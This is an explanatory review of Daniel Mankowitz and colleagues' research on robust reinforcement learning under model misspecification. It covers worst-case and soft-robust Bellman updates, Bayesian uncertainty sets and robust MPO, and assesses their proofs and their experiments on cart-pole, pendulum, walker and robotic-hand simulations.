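# Daniel Mankowitz's work on robust reinforcement learning under model misspecification

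## Model misspecification and planning for the worst case

Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to train decision-making software so that it keeps working when its environment behaves differently from the one it learned in. A common example is a cart that slides left and right to keep a pole upright. A program can master this task in a simulator with a half-meter pole, then fail at the same task, with the same reward, when the pole is much longer and responds differently to the same push.

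Robot arms pose the same problem. In *Learning Robust Options*, Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018) describe a two-link arm that has to lift a box. The equations that govern the arm differ for each of three arm lengths, and a program that has learned on one arm may fail with the others. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020, gives the example of a factory that replaces an arm with one whose specifications differ slightly. It uses the term "model misspecification" for the general situation in which an agent trains in one environment and then performs in a perturbed version of it. The perturbation can come from noisy sensors, noisy motors, delayed actions or changes in the weather, among other things, but the paper concentrates on changes in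 the dynamics, meaning the way one situation leads to the next.

Daniel Mankowitz is the first author of both papers. He wrote the earlier one at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, and the later one at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His publication list on the bibliography site CSAuthors runs from 2011 to 2024 and includes a 2023 article in *Nature* on using deep reinforcement learning to discover faster sorting algorithms.

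### Learning from a single model

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state, which for the cart consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The agent takes an action, here a push to the left or right, and receives a reward, here 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical. A transition model gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to every action in every state.

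A good policy collects a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and the action-value function Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent starts with action a. The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it:

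V(s) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here a is the action that the policy picks in s, r is the reward, and the sum runs over all next states s′. If the policy picks actions at random, the right-hand side becomes an average over those actions.

The agent starts without knowing V and learns it by correcting its guesses. After each step, it compares its estimate for the previous state with the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. The difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and the agent adjusts its estimate to reduce this error. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic learns values from TD errors, while the actor, which is the policy, shifts probability toward actions to which the critic assigns high values.

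All of these estimates depend on the transition model that generated the experience. In the 2018 paper, Mankowitz and colleagues list three ways that model can be wrong. Engineers may have fitted it to a small and noisy batch of data, or they may have simplified it on purpose. They may also have derived it correctly from physics, but for a machine whose exact length or mass they do not know. The experiments concern the last case, though the theory applies to all three.

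### The robust Markov decision process

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set, a collection 𝒫 of transition models any one of which might turn out to be the true one. For the cart, the set might hold a handful of pole lengths. States, actions, rewards and discount factor stay as they were. A robust policy is one that maximizes the lowest expected return over the set:

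maximize over π: [ min over p ∈ 𝒫 of E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, p ) ]

The papers use "inf" (infimum) where this formula has "min"; the two are the same for a finite set of models. The formula can be read as a game in which the agent commits to a policy π, and then an opponent, called nature in the literature, chooses the model under which that policy performs worst.

Two works from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, supplied the standard way of solving this game. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on which Mankowitz is a co-author, build on both. The central tool is a robust Bellman equation:

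V(s) = r(s, a) + γ · [ min over p ∈ 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

The set 𝒫(s, a) contains the next-state distributions that nature may choose from after action a in state s. Apart from the minimum, this is the ordinary equation, and its right-hand side is still a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different sets of value estimates shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor γ. Repeating it therefore moves any starting guess toward a single answer, and at γ = 0.9 fifty repetitions leave at most about half a percent of the initial error. The minimum preserves the contraction because the worst-case values under two sets of estimates never differ by more than the largest difference between the estimates.

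Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent earns a reward of 1 for an action, the discount factor is 0.9, and the uncertainty set holds three models. The nominal model, the unperturbed one the agent trains in, leads to a state that the critic values at 10. The other two models lead to states valued at 8 and 2. An ordinary critic computes the target 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.0, while a worst-case critic computes 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the current estimate is 9, the ordinary TD error is +1.0 and the robust one is −6.2, so the same step in the simulator raises the ordinary critic's estimate and lowers the worst-case critic's.

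The agent in this example never visited the state worth 2. Its transitions followed the nominal model, and the algorithm separately computed where the other models would have led from the same state and action. This kind of training therefore needs a simulator, or some other set of models, that can compute these alternative next states.

If the agent also has a second action that earns 1 but leads to a state worth 6 under all three models, that action's target is 6.4 for either critic. The ordinary agent prefers the first action, at 10.0 against 6.4, while the robust agent prefers the second, at 6.4 against 2.8. If the world behaves as the nominal model predicts, the robust agent's conservatism has lost it 3.6 units of return for protection it did not need. Any protection against the worst case involves some conservatism, but two features of the robust MDP can make the agent far more conservative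 than the actual danger warrants.

### Why the worst case is often too bad

One of these features is rectangularity, the assumption that makes the robust Bellman equation valid. The equation takes a separate minimum at every state and action, which is legitimate only if nature's choice at one state and action doesn't restrict its choices at any other. The uncertainty set must therefore be a Cartesian product of separate sets 𝒫(s, a), one for each state and action.

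Rectangularity lets the algorithm search for the worst model separately at each state and action. Each search finds the lowest expected next value, and the Bellman equation passes the results from state to state. Without rectangularity, the worst-case transitions in one state depend on those chosen in others, so the algorithm has to compare whole models. Derman and colleagues state that the uncertainty set must be rectangular for the problem to be computationally tractable, though they also point to several attempts to get around the requirement.

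The drawback of rectangularity is that the worst case may include changes that cannot happen in the real world. A real pole keeps one length throughout an episode, but under rectangularity it can be short in one state and long in the next, whichever is worse at that moment. With three possible pole lengths and only ten state-action pairs, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, composite models, nearly all of which describe no pole that anyone could build.

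Suppose a policy collects rewards of 4 and then 10 over two steps with a short pole, and 10 and then 4 with a long one. Ignoring the discount, the total is 14 with either pole, so 14 is the true worst case. If the model assumes that the pole can change between steps, the worst case falls to 4 + 4 = 8. This is still a valid guarantee, because the sequences it covers include those in which the pole stays the same length. But a policy that maximizes this lower figure may avoid good actions to guard against a sequence of events that cannot happen. The assumption is much easier to defend when the dynamics do change from moment to moment, as with gusts of wind.

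Derman and colleagues give the example of a chess player who has some idea of how the opponent tends to play, expressed as a set of possible transition models, and plans each move against the worst of them. Under rectangularity, the player assumes the worst reply in every position independently, even though some of those positions could never occur in the same game, and so guards against a combination of threats that no single opponent could carry out.

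The other source of excess caution is the size of the uncertainty set. It is hard to know which models belong in the set, so an unsure designer will tend to include too many. Adding a model can lower the worst-case value but never raise it. In the numerical example above, a fourth model leading to a state worth −5 would lower the target from 2.8 to −3.5, however improbable that model was, because the minimum does not depend on probability. A set that is too small is also a problem, because the guarantee covers only the models inside it. Esther Derman's papers with Mankowitz address this trade-off by averaging over the models or by learning the set from data.

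### A policy gradient for the worst case

*Learning Robust Options*, which came out at the AAAI conference in 2018, predates those remedies and takes the worst case at full strength. An option is an action that extends over time. It consists of a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a probability of stopping in each state; "swing the arm up" could be one. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, earlier robust methods had relied on value functions and single-step actions. Their own method adjusts the parameters θ of a policy directly, in whatever direction raises the lowest expected return over the uncertainty set from a given start state. That direction is the gradient

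∇J(θ) = Σ d̂(x) Σ ∇π(x, a) Q(x, a)

where the outer sum runs over states x and the inner one over actions a. Richard Sutton and colleagues had derived a formula of this shape in 2000 for a single model. In the robust version, Q is the worst-case action value. The weight d̂(x), which measures how often the agent visits state x, counts visits in a world where nature has picked the worst transition at every step. The gradient thus gives weight to bad regions of the state space that the agent might seldom see under the nominal model.

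The algorithm runs the current policy in the nominal model and fits a critic to the resulting trajectories, using worst-case targets. Once the critic converges, the algorithm updates the policy parameters along the gradient and repeats both steps.

The paper proves that, under this procedure, the gradient of the worst-case objective tends to zero, so the policy approaches a point where small changes in its parameters no longer improve the worst case to first order. The conditions are fairly strict. The critic's features must match the policy's gradient in a particular way, and the critic must be the best fit to the robust action values. The policy must have bounded second derivatives, and the step sizes must shrink toward zero while their sum grows without limit. The paper also assumes that the critic's function class contains the optimal value function. Even under these conditions, the policy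 may reach only a local optimum, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence. The theorem also weights states by d̂, while the algorithm gathers its trajectories in the nominal model, where the agent visits a different mix of states.

The experiments used the cart and pole and a second simulated task, Acrobot, in which a two-link arm with a motor only at the elbow must swing up to a given height. The uncertainty sets contained five pole lengths between 0.5 and 5 meters and five arm masses between 1 and 5 kilograms. Agents trained with the lowest value in each range.

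With simple linear features, options trained without robustness surprised the researchers by balancing every pole they tried on the cart, up to 5 meters. The agent had divided the state space into two large regions, pushing right in one and left in the other. A longer pole moved the system to a slightly different state, but usually one in the same region, where the same push was still correct. Mankowitz and colleagues conclude that coarse representations may sometimes give robustness "for free".

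The researchers also trained one deep network on both tasks, with a separate output layer for each task serving as an option. Without robustness, the network learned both tasks at their nominal settings but performed worse as the pole or the arm changed, most severely with the pole. With the worst-case TD error in its loss function, it solved both tasks across the whole test range. For Acrobot, that range extended to 5.5 kilograms, slightly beyond the training range.

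These results are only loosely connected to the theorem. The linear experiment used a constant learning rate, although the proof requires a shrinking one, and robust training brought no visible benefit in that experiment. The benefit appeared in the deep network, which the paper presents as an online version of the same algorithm. But that network learns action values and picks the action with the highest value, instead of following the policy gradient that the proof analyzes, so the evidence for its robustness comes only from the two simulated tasks.

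## Two ways to reduce excessive caution: averaging over models and Bayesian exploration

### Averaging over the uncertainty set

In *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2018) argue for a compromise between trusting the nominal model and preparing only for the worst. They use the example of someone choosing between founding a startup, which may bring a fortune or end in bankruptcy, and teaching in a school, which pays little but carries almost no risk. A worst-case planner always chooses teaching, however good the business idea.

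Their method keeps the uncertainty set but replaces the minimum over its models with an average. The designer gives every model p a weight ω(p), with the weights summing to 1, and the soft-robust policy maximizes

J̄(π) = Σ ω(p) J_p(π)

Here J_p(π) is the long-run average reward per step that policy π earns under model p. The theory uses this average in place of a discounted return. Putting all the weight on the nominal model gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and moving weight to unfavorable models makes the agent more cautious.

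Running the policy in every model and averaging the results would be slow, so the algorithm averages the models themselves:

p̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ ω(p) p(s′ | s, a)

In the earlier example, three models led to states worth 10, 8 and 2. Equal weights give an average next value of 6.67 and a target of 1 + 0.9 × 6.67 = 7.0, compared with 10.0 for the ordinary critic and 2.8 for the worst-case one. The alternative action was worth 6.4, so the soft-robust agent chooses the first action, like the ordinary agent, and loses no value if the nominal model is right. Averaging also makes a badly chosen set of models less harmful. With a weight of 1%, the improbable fourth model that cut the worst-case target to −3.5 lowers the soft-robust target only from 7.0 to 6.9.

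The algorithm, SR-AC, takes the uncertainty set, the weights and the nominal model as inputs. At each step the agent picks an action from its current policy, acts in the nominal model and receives a reward r. It moves a running estimate Ĵ of the average reward slightly toward r, and then computes the soft-robust TD error:

δ = r − Ĵ + Σ p̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

The expected value of the next state under the average model replaces the value of the state the agent actually reached. The critic and the actor both learn from δ. The actor makes the chosen action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

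The paper proves that SR-AC converges, with probability 1, to within any chosen distance of a local maximum of J̄, provided that the critic's approximation error biases the policy gradient by a small enough amount. The proof assumes that, under every policy and every model in the set, the agent can reach any state from any other without falling into a fixed cycle. The policy must vary smoothly with its parameters, which must stay bounded, and the critic's features must be linearly independent and unable to represent a constant. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The actor's step sizes must also shrink faster than the critic's, so that the critic has nearly settled before the policy moves. The proof treats the agent's states as coming from the average model, although the algorithm acts in the nominal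 one, so strictly the guarantee covers the algorithm only when those two models coincide.

### When the average model gives the wrong average

SR-AC relies on the paper's Corollary 3.1, which equates the average return over the models with the return in the average model. A small example shows that this equality can fail. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step in state A and 0 in state B. It moves from B to A with probability 0.5. It moves from A to B with probability 0.1 under one of two equally likely models and 0.9 under the other.

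If q is the probability of leaving A, the agent spends a fraction 0.5 / (0.5 + q) of its time there in the long run. The average reward is therefore 0.833 when q is 0.1 and 0.357 when q is 0.9, and the mean of the two is about 0.595. The average model has q = 0.5 and yields a reward of 0.5.

The discrepancy arises because the proof multiplies the average transition probability by the average value of the next state, as if the two were independent. In the example, being in A instead of B is worth 1.67 when q is 0.1 but 0.71 when q is 0.9, because the agent will return to A and face the same q. Derman and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that they treat repeated visits to a state as visits to different states, each with its own draw from the weights. The average model's 0.5 is correct if the model is redrawn at every step, since the agent then has an even chance of leaving A each time,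 but the correct figure is 0.595 if one model is drawn and kept.

The appendix calls this assumption a "stationary model." *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) explains that the uncertain parameters can change from one visit to the next, but their distribution stays the same.

Poles and pendulums do not change during an episode, so the one-draw case is the relevant one for the experiments. The error can also change which policy looks best. If the agent could switch to an alternative with a steady reward of 0.55 per step, switching would look better under the average model, although staying averages 0.595. The error does not always favor caution. If the uncertainty is instead about the probability of moving from B to A, and the agent leaves A with probability 0.5, the true average is 0.405, but the average model still gives 0.5.

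Worst-case values do not have this problem. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) cites Iyengar's 2005 result that, for a rectangular set and a policy that depends only on the current state, the worst-case value is the same whether nature makes one fixed choice for each state and action or chooses again on every visit. In the example, nature would choose 0.9 every time, so the reward is 0.357 in both cases.

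Later work discusses the distinction directly. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the 2018 method takes the average inside the return calculation instead of outside it. They propose a "static" objective, in which the model is unknown but does not change, and bound the gap between the static and averaged-model returns by

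γ · r_max / (1 − γ) · ε

where r_max is the largest possible reward and ε measures how much the agent's discounted state visits differ between any two models. The average model is thus a good substitute when all the models send the agent to much the same places. The static problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general solution is unlikely. In a test with five states and three actions, policies planned with the average model earned less than their predicted return on average, and the shortfall was only slightly smaller than when the researchers planned directly from observed transition frequencies. The static objective removed it.

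Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, describe solving the average model as the simplest approximate method for static problems like this one. They also note that the state an agent has reached is evidence about which model is true. In the two-state example, an agent that has just stayed in A twice in a row should multiply the odds of the q = 0.1 model against the other by 81, but the average model still assumes q = 0.5. When the dynamics instead vary at random from one period to the next, Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that the return depends only on the expected transition probabilities in each period, so the average model is exact.

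### Tests of the soft-robust agent

The 2018 paper's first experiment turns the startup dilemma into a seven-state problem with a single decision. The startup gains or loses 100,000, an intermediate strategy gains 5,000 or loses 100, and teaching pays 2,000 or nothing. All three have the same probability of success, nominally 0.8, and the uncertainty set contains the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The expected reward is a linear function of that probability, so averaging the models introduces no error here.

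The ordinary agent did best when success was likely and worst when it was not. The robust agent's reward was stable but lower than the soft-robust agent's. However, the rewards listed in the appendix do not explain that gap. One of the two weightings puts 47% on the lowest success probability, 0.1, which makes the average 0.37. At that average, the intermediate strategy is worth about 1,777, teaching 736 and the startup −26,400, so the soft-robust agent should choose the intermediate strategy. The robust agent should choose it too, because at 0.1 it is worth 410 and teaching 200. Teaching wins only below about 3%. An exact worst-case planner would have matched the soft-robust agent, so the difference probably reflects how the robust agent learned rather than its objective.

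The other two experiments use deep networks with discounted returns and constant learning rates, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover them. For the cart and pole, the researchers built the soft-robust TD error into a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns action values. They sampled five pole lengths around a nominal length of 0.3 and trained every agent at the nominal length. The ordinary agent did well near that length but lost reward at the extremes, while the robust agent's reward stayed steady. The soft-robust agent did better than the robust agent near the nominal length and better than the ordinary agent with longer poles. With a second set of weights, it behaved much like the robust agent. The weights therefore matter, but the researchers drew them at random, so the results don't show how to choose them.

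The third task was to swing a pendulum upright with a continuously adjustable force. The uncertainty set held ten masses around a nominal value of 2, and the agents used DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. As the mass changed, the ordinary agent's score suddenly dropped below the robust agent's. The soft-robust agent was less sensitive to the change than the ordinary agent and scored higher than the robust one. Results varied so much between episodes that the researchers ran 800 test episodes per setting and scored each agent by its best 200-episode average. An agent could fail in the other 600 episodes and still get a high score, so this is a poor measure of reliability.

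Lobo and colleagues, an outside group, compared a soft-robust agent of this type with their own method, which gives extra weight to the worst models. They used a simulator of tumor growth in which the agent decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. Once they had chosen a suitable balance between average and worst-case performance, their method did better both on average and across the worst tenth of models. Averaging alone can give the same score to a policy that is mediocre under every model and one that is excellent under most but disastrous under a few. Mankowitz and colleagues nevertheless included a soft-robust variant in their later work on continuous control.

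### Learning the uncertainty set from experience

The weights a soft-robust agent gives to different models stay fixed however much experience it gathers. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman and colleagues go back to optimizing for the worst case, but they use incoming data to update the uncertainty set and add a bonus that encourages the agent to gather more data.

The method represents the agent's beliefs about each state and action with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. In practice, the agent keeps counts. If an action can lead to three states and the agent starts with a count of 1 for each, then after it has reached them 6, 2 and 1 times, the counts are 7, 3 and 2. The posterior mean, which is the agent's best estimate of the transition probabilities, is then 7/12, 3/12 and 2/12.

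The posterior uncertainty set contains every distribution p whose total absolute difference from the posterior mean m is at most a radius ψ:

Σ | p(s′) − m(s′) | ≤ ψ

With ψ = 0.2, nature can move a probability of 0.1 from the best next state to the worst. If the three states are worth 10, 8 and 2, this lowers the expected next value from 8.17 to 7.37. The paper keeps ψ fixed because recomputing it as the data change would take too much computation. New observations therefore move the set without shrinking it, so some pessimism remains no matter how much the agent learns.

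Since the set depends on data, the robust action values Q̂ computed from it are uncertain too. The Uncertainty Robust Bellman Equation (URBE) gives an upper bound w on their variance:

w(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² Σ π(a′ | s′) E[p̂(s′ | s, a)] w(s′, a′)

The sum runs over next states and actions, and p̂ is the worst-case transition. The term ν is the local uncertainty, which comes from not knowing where this action leads. The second term passes back uncertainty about later steps. It uses γ² because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The algorithm starts with w = 0 after the last step of an episode and works backward. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that, under the worst-case model, the agent never returns to a state within an episode.

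For a Dirichlet posterior, the variance of a transition probability divided by its mean is at most 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. The paper therefore sets ν to β²/n, where β is a constant the designer chooses. It extends the bound from the posterior to the worst-case transition on the grounds that the uncertainty set is closed, but closedness is not enough to prove that the bound still holds.

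At the start of each episode the algorithm samples a model from the posterior. As observations come in, it updates the counts, the set, Q̂ and w. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

Q̂(s, a) + ζ √w(s, a)

where ζ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each action. The bonus can be negative, but an action with an uncertain value gets more chances to come out on top.

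This helps because a purely worst-case agent avoids any action that looks bad under the worst model, so it never learns whether that model is realistic. In the earlier example, the risky action has a robust value of 2.8 and the safe one 6.4. If only the risky action's value is uncertain and √w is 5, the agent tries the risky action about 24% of the time. Good results shift the uncertainty set favorably and raise Q̂. If the results are bad, Q̂ stays low while the bonus shrinks, and once √w has fallen to 1, the agent chooses the risky action about once in 6,000 choices.

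### Tests of the Bayesian method

The first test was another seven-state problem. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.14, while three others each give 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Their expected reward is p, so the risk is worth taking only when p is above 0.14. The researchers changed p during the run from 0.001 to 0.8, then to 0.1 and then to 0.9, so a risky action was the better choice only in the second and fourth phases.

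They compared URBE with a robust agent that always played safe and with the Uncertainty Bellman Equation (UBE), a 2018 method by Brendan O'Donoghue and colleagues that explores with a similar bonus but without worst-case values. Over ten runs, URBE collected more reward than UBE, and the robust agent earned a stable reward but was overly conservative. On this schedule, though, caution loses much more reward than recklessness. If the four phases are equally long, always playing safe earns 0.14 per episode, while always taking the risk earns 0.45, or 91% of the 0.495 that perfect switching earns.

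The Dirichlet counts also give old and new observations equal weight, so the posterior adapts slowly when the dynamics change. If the success probability changed to 0.8 after 1,000 failures, the agent would need more than 200 further attempts before its posterior mean rose above 0.14.

URBE solves a robust optimization problem in every episode, which is too slow for larger tasks. The deep version, DQN-URBE, uses a fixed, finite uncertainty set. Its network has one output for robust action values and another for w, and it estimates visit counts from the network's internal features. Derman and colleagues concede that this violates several assumptions of the theory, because the agent can return to earlier states, its policy changes during learning, and the network only approximates the solution to URBE. They defend it as a heuristic that works well in practice. Since DQN-URBE does not update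 the uncertainty set from data, the deep experiments test only the exploration bonus.

In the first of them, a simulated Mars rover had to cross a 10 × 10 grid within 200 steps. Each move toward the goal carried a probability p of ending the episode with a penalty. The agents trained at a nominal p of 0.005, with an uncertainty set of 15 values sampled between 0 and 1. Robust DQN never reached the goal, even at the nominal p. This is unsurprising, because the largest of 15 uniform draws averages about 0.94, and no rover could expect to cross the grid with p that high. Ordinary DQN and DQN-UBE did well at the nominal p but were the most sensitive to changes in p, and above 0.2 DQN-UBE scored worse than Robust DQN. DQN-URBE earned a high reward at the nominal p and lost less as p rose. It still reached the goal in some episodes at p = 0.2. A route with 15 dangerous moves would succeed about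 93% of the time at p = 0.005 but only 4% at p = 0.2, so reaching the goal at p = 0.2 is weak evidence of a good policy.

For Cartpole, the nominal pole length was 0.75 and the set contained 15 lengths sampled around it. DQN-URBE scored best both at the nominal length and with longer poles. Robust DQN was stable but overly cautious, and DQN-UBE was the most sensitive to the change in length.

The researchers also lengthened the pole from 0.75 to 1.25 during training, after DQN-URBE and robust DQN had both converged. DQN-URBE had converged more slowly, but it recovered from the change and reached the maximum reward, while robust DQN never regained its earlier level. The hyperparameters listed for DQN-URBE reduce random actions to 1 in 100,000. If robust DQN used the same schedule, it had almost stopped exploring by the time the pole changed, whereas DQN-URBE still had its exploration bonus.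 The comparison included neither DQN-UBE nor a robust DQN that kept exploring at random, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from this particular bonus rather than from continued exploration of any kind.

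## A worst-case critic for continuous control: the ICLR 2020 paper

Most of the agents described so far choose among a few actions, such as pushing a cart left or right. An agent controlling a simulated walking body must choose a force for every joint at every step, and each force can take any value within a range. Mankowitz and colleagues applied worst-case training to these problems. Their method keeps the uncertainty set fixed and has no exploration bonus. They added it to an existing continuous control algorithm by changing only the critic.

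### How MPO works

The existing algorithm is Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO). Its inventors, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, treat the search for a good policy as a problem of statistical inference. They suppose that the agent will succeed and work out which actions it most likely took. The algorithm repeats three steps:

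1. **Evaluate actions.** The critic Q learns from stored experience by reducing the squared TD error, (r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))², where the current policy picks the next action a′. A periodically updated copy of the critic supplies Q(s′, a′), which keeps the target from shifting at every update.
2. **Reweight them.** For each stored state, the algorithm samples some actions from the current policy (15 in the ICLR experiments) and weights each in proportion to exp(Q(s, a)/η). The lower the temperature η, the more weight goes to the best actions. The algorithm sets η so that the reweighted distribution stays within a fixed Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, of the current policy.
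3. **Fit the policy.** The policy network learns to reproduce the weighted actions, as in ordinary supervised learning, with a further limit on how far it may move.

In the earlier example, an ordinary critic valued two actions at 10.0 and 6.4. If the policy starts by choosing each half the time, then with the KL limit of 0.1 that Mankowitz and colleagues use, η is about 3.8 and the probability of choosing the first action rises to 72%.

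### The change that makes it robust

Robust MPO (R-MPO) replaces the critic's target in the first step with

r + γ · min over p ∈ 𝒫(s, a) of Q(s′_p, a′)

where s′_p is the next state that model p produces from s and a. As in the earlier worst-case training, the agent acts only in the nominal simulator, and the program runs the perturbed ones from each recorded state and action. In the example, the first action is now worth 2.8 against 6.4, so its share falls to 28%. The other two steps stay the same, and the policy becomes cautious only because its critic is.

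The perturbed simulators run for only one step at a time, starting from states that the nominal simulator has reached. The agent never runs a whole episode with a long pole, so the critic has to extrapolate to states that only a long pole would produce. The method also takes the minimum separately at each step, so the pole can change length mid-swing, as rectangularity allows.

The formula as printed is further biased toward pessimism because each value inside the minimum depends on a randomly drawn next action, and the lowest of several noisy values tends to be below the lowest of their averages. If three next states were all worth 5 and the draws added independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum would average about 4.15. Averaging each value over many drawn actions before taking the minimum would remove most of this bias.

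The paper also gives an entropy-regularized version, RE-MPO. It reduces the reward at every step by a penalty of τ, a constant, times the KL divergence between the current policy and the previous one. MPO already limits each change of policy, but with the penalty, the critic's values also account for those changes. The penalty is meant to encourage exploration and keep the agent from settling too early on a poor policy. RE-MPO did no worse than R-MPO on average and clearly better on one task, Cheetah, so the main experiments use it. SRE-MPO, the soft-robust variant, replaces the minimum with an equally weighted average over the models, and E-MPO is the non-robust baseline with the same penalty.

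### The contraction result and its error bound

Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the robust Bellman update remains a contraction when it includes the KL penalty. For a fixed policy, the reward and the penalty do not depend on the value estimates, so they cancel when comparing the updates of two sets of estimates, U and V, and only the worst-case next values differ. Where U gives the higher result, applying V's worst model to U cannot shrink the gap, and the resulting gap is at most γ times the largest difference between U and V. The soft-robust case is simpler because both updates use the same average model.

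The evaluation step therefore has a single correct answer for each policy. The theorem does not prove that the full three-step algorithm finds the best robust policy. The penalty also depends on the previous policy, so the update changes from one iteration to the next.

For value iteration, which repeats the update with the best available policy each time, the paper bounds the loss after N rounds:

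‖V* − V^πN‖ ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)² + 2γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ) · ‖V* − V₀‖

V* is the optimal robust value, V^πN is the value of the policy after N rounds, V₀ is the initial guess, and ε is the function approximator's largest error at any state in any round. The second term shrinks as N grows. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, it falls to 1% of the initial error after about 985 rounds. The first term remains, and at that discount factor it equals 19,800ε.

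Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step, so discounted returns, ignoring the KL penalty, are at most 100. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.005 at every state, and training a neural network on sampled states does not guarantee this. The case for the method has to rest on its experiments, which Mankowitz and colleagues call their most significant contribution.

### Nine simulated bodies

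The main experiments use nine tasks from the DeepMind control suite, which runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each task, the researchers picked one physical parameter, put three of its values in the uncertainty set and held out three others for testing. The nominal model used the smallest training value. Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every run five times.

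| Task | Parameter | Training values | Held-out values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swingup | Pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Cartpole balance | Pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Pendulum swingup | Ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Acrobot swingup | First pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.025, 1.05 | 1.15, 1.2, 1.25 |
| Hopper hop | Calf length (m) | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 |
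| Hopper stand | Calf length (m) | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.475, 0.5 |
| Walker walk, Walker run | Thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |
| Cheetah run | Torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |

The held-out values differ greatly in difficulty. Two of the three pole lengths for Cartpole swingup and one for Cartpole balance lie between training lengths, and the others are at most 0.2 meters longer than the longest training pole. All the Pendulum masses are outside the training range, by up to 21%. The Walker's thighs are 40% to 60% longer than any in training, and even the shortest exceeds the longest training length by four times the width of the training range. A worst-case guarantee covers only models inside the uncertainty set, so success on the Walker tasks must come from generalization that the theory doesn't describe.

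RE-MPO scored higher than E-MPO on all nine tasks. SRE-MPO beat E-MPO on eight and never outperformed RE-MPO. The paper shows these results as bar charts without printed scores, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their exact size.

The soft-robust agent failed on Cheetah, the only task where the held-out values and the other training values lie on opposite sides of the nominal model. The uncertainty set contains longer torsos, while the test uses shorter ones. Averaging over the set pulls the critic toward bodies less like those in the test, which may explain the failure. RE-MPO still improved on the baseline there, even though its uncertainty set contained no short torsos.

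On the walking task, the worst-case agent learned to drag one leg, while the non-robust agent walked with a regular gait. The dragging gait worked better than the regular one when the walker's thighs were longer.

The researchers also tested the robust agents from the nominal model upward, with eight pole lengths for Cartpole balance and six settings for Pendulum, to see how much performance they lost in ordinary conditions. Both were competitive with E-MPO at the nominal setting, so their conservatism reduced performance little. The soft-robust agent did better than the worst-case one for small changes but fell behind as the changes grew. All eight pole lengths, from 0.5 to 1.9 meters, are within the training range, and only one Pendulum setting is outside it, although the researchers describe the test as reaching well outside the training set.

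In a much larger problem, a simulated Shadow hand, a robotic hand with human-like fingers, had to turn a cube to a given orientation. The agent received 79 numbers describing the hand, the cube and the goal, and set 20 motor velocities at each step. Episodes lasted 200 steps, or about 10 seconds. The training cubes were 5.0, 4.4 and 4.0 centimeters wide, and the held-out cubes were 4.2, 3.6 and 3.0. After 6,000 episodes, repeated over five runs, RE-MPO outperformed E-MPO, with the largest advantage on the smaller cubes. The paper reports no soft-robust result for the hand.

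### More data, or more varied data?

A robust agent trains on three next states for every one the baseline uses, so its advantage might come from having more data. To check this, Mankowitz and colleagues trained the non-robust agent for three times as many episodes on Cartpole balance and Pendulum swingup. The extra training didn't help and sometimes made the agent worse, which they attribute to overfitting to the nominal simulator.

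But the extra data came from that same simulator, while the robust agent's next states came from three. A better control is domain randomization, which trains an ordinary agent in many varied simulators and averages the learning errors. In the first version, the non-robust agent trained on the same three perturbations in the robust agent's uncertainty set, and RE-MPO did significantly better on both tasks. In the second version, on Pendulum only, the randomized agent trained on 100 perturbations and improved, but still didn't outperform RE-MPO.

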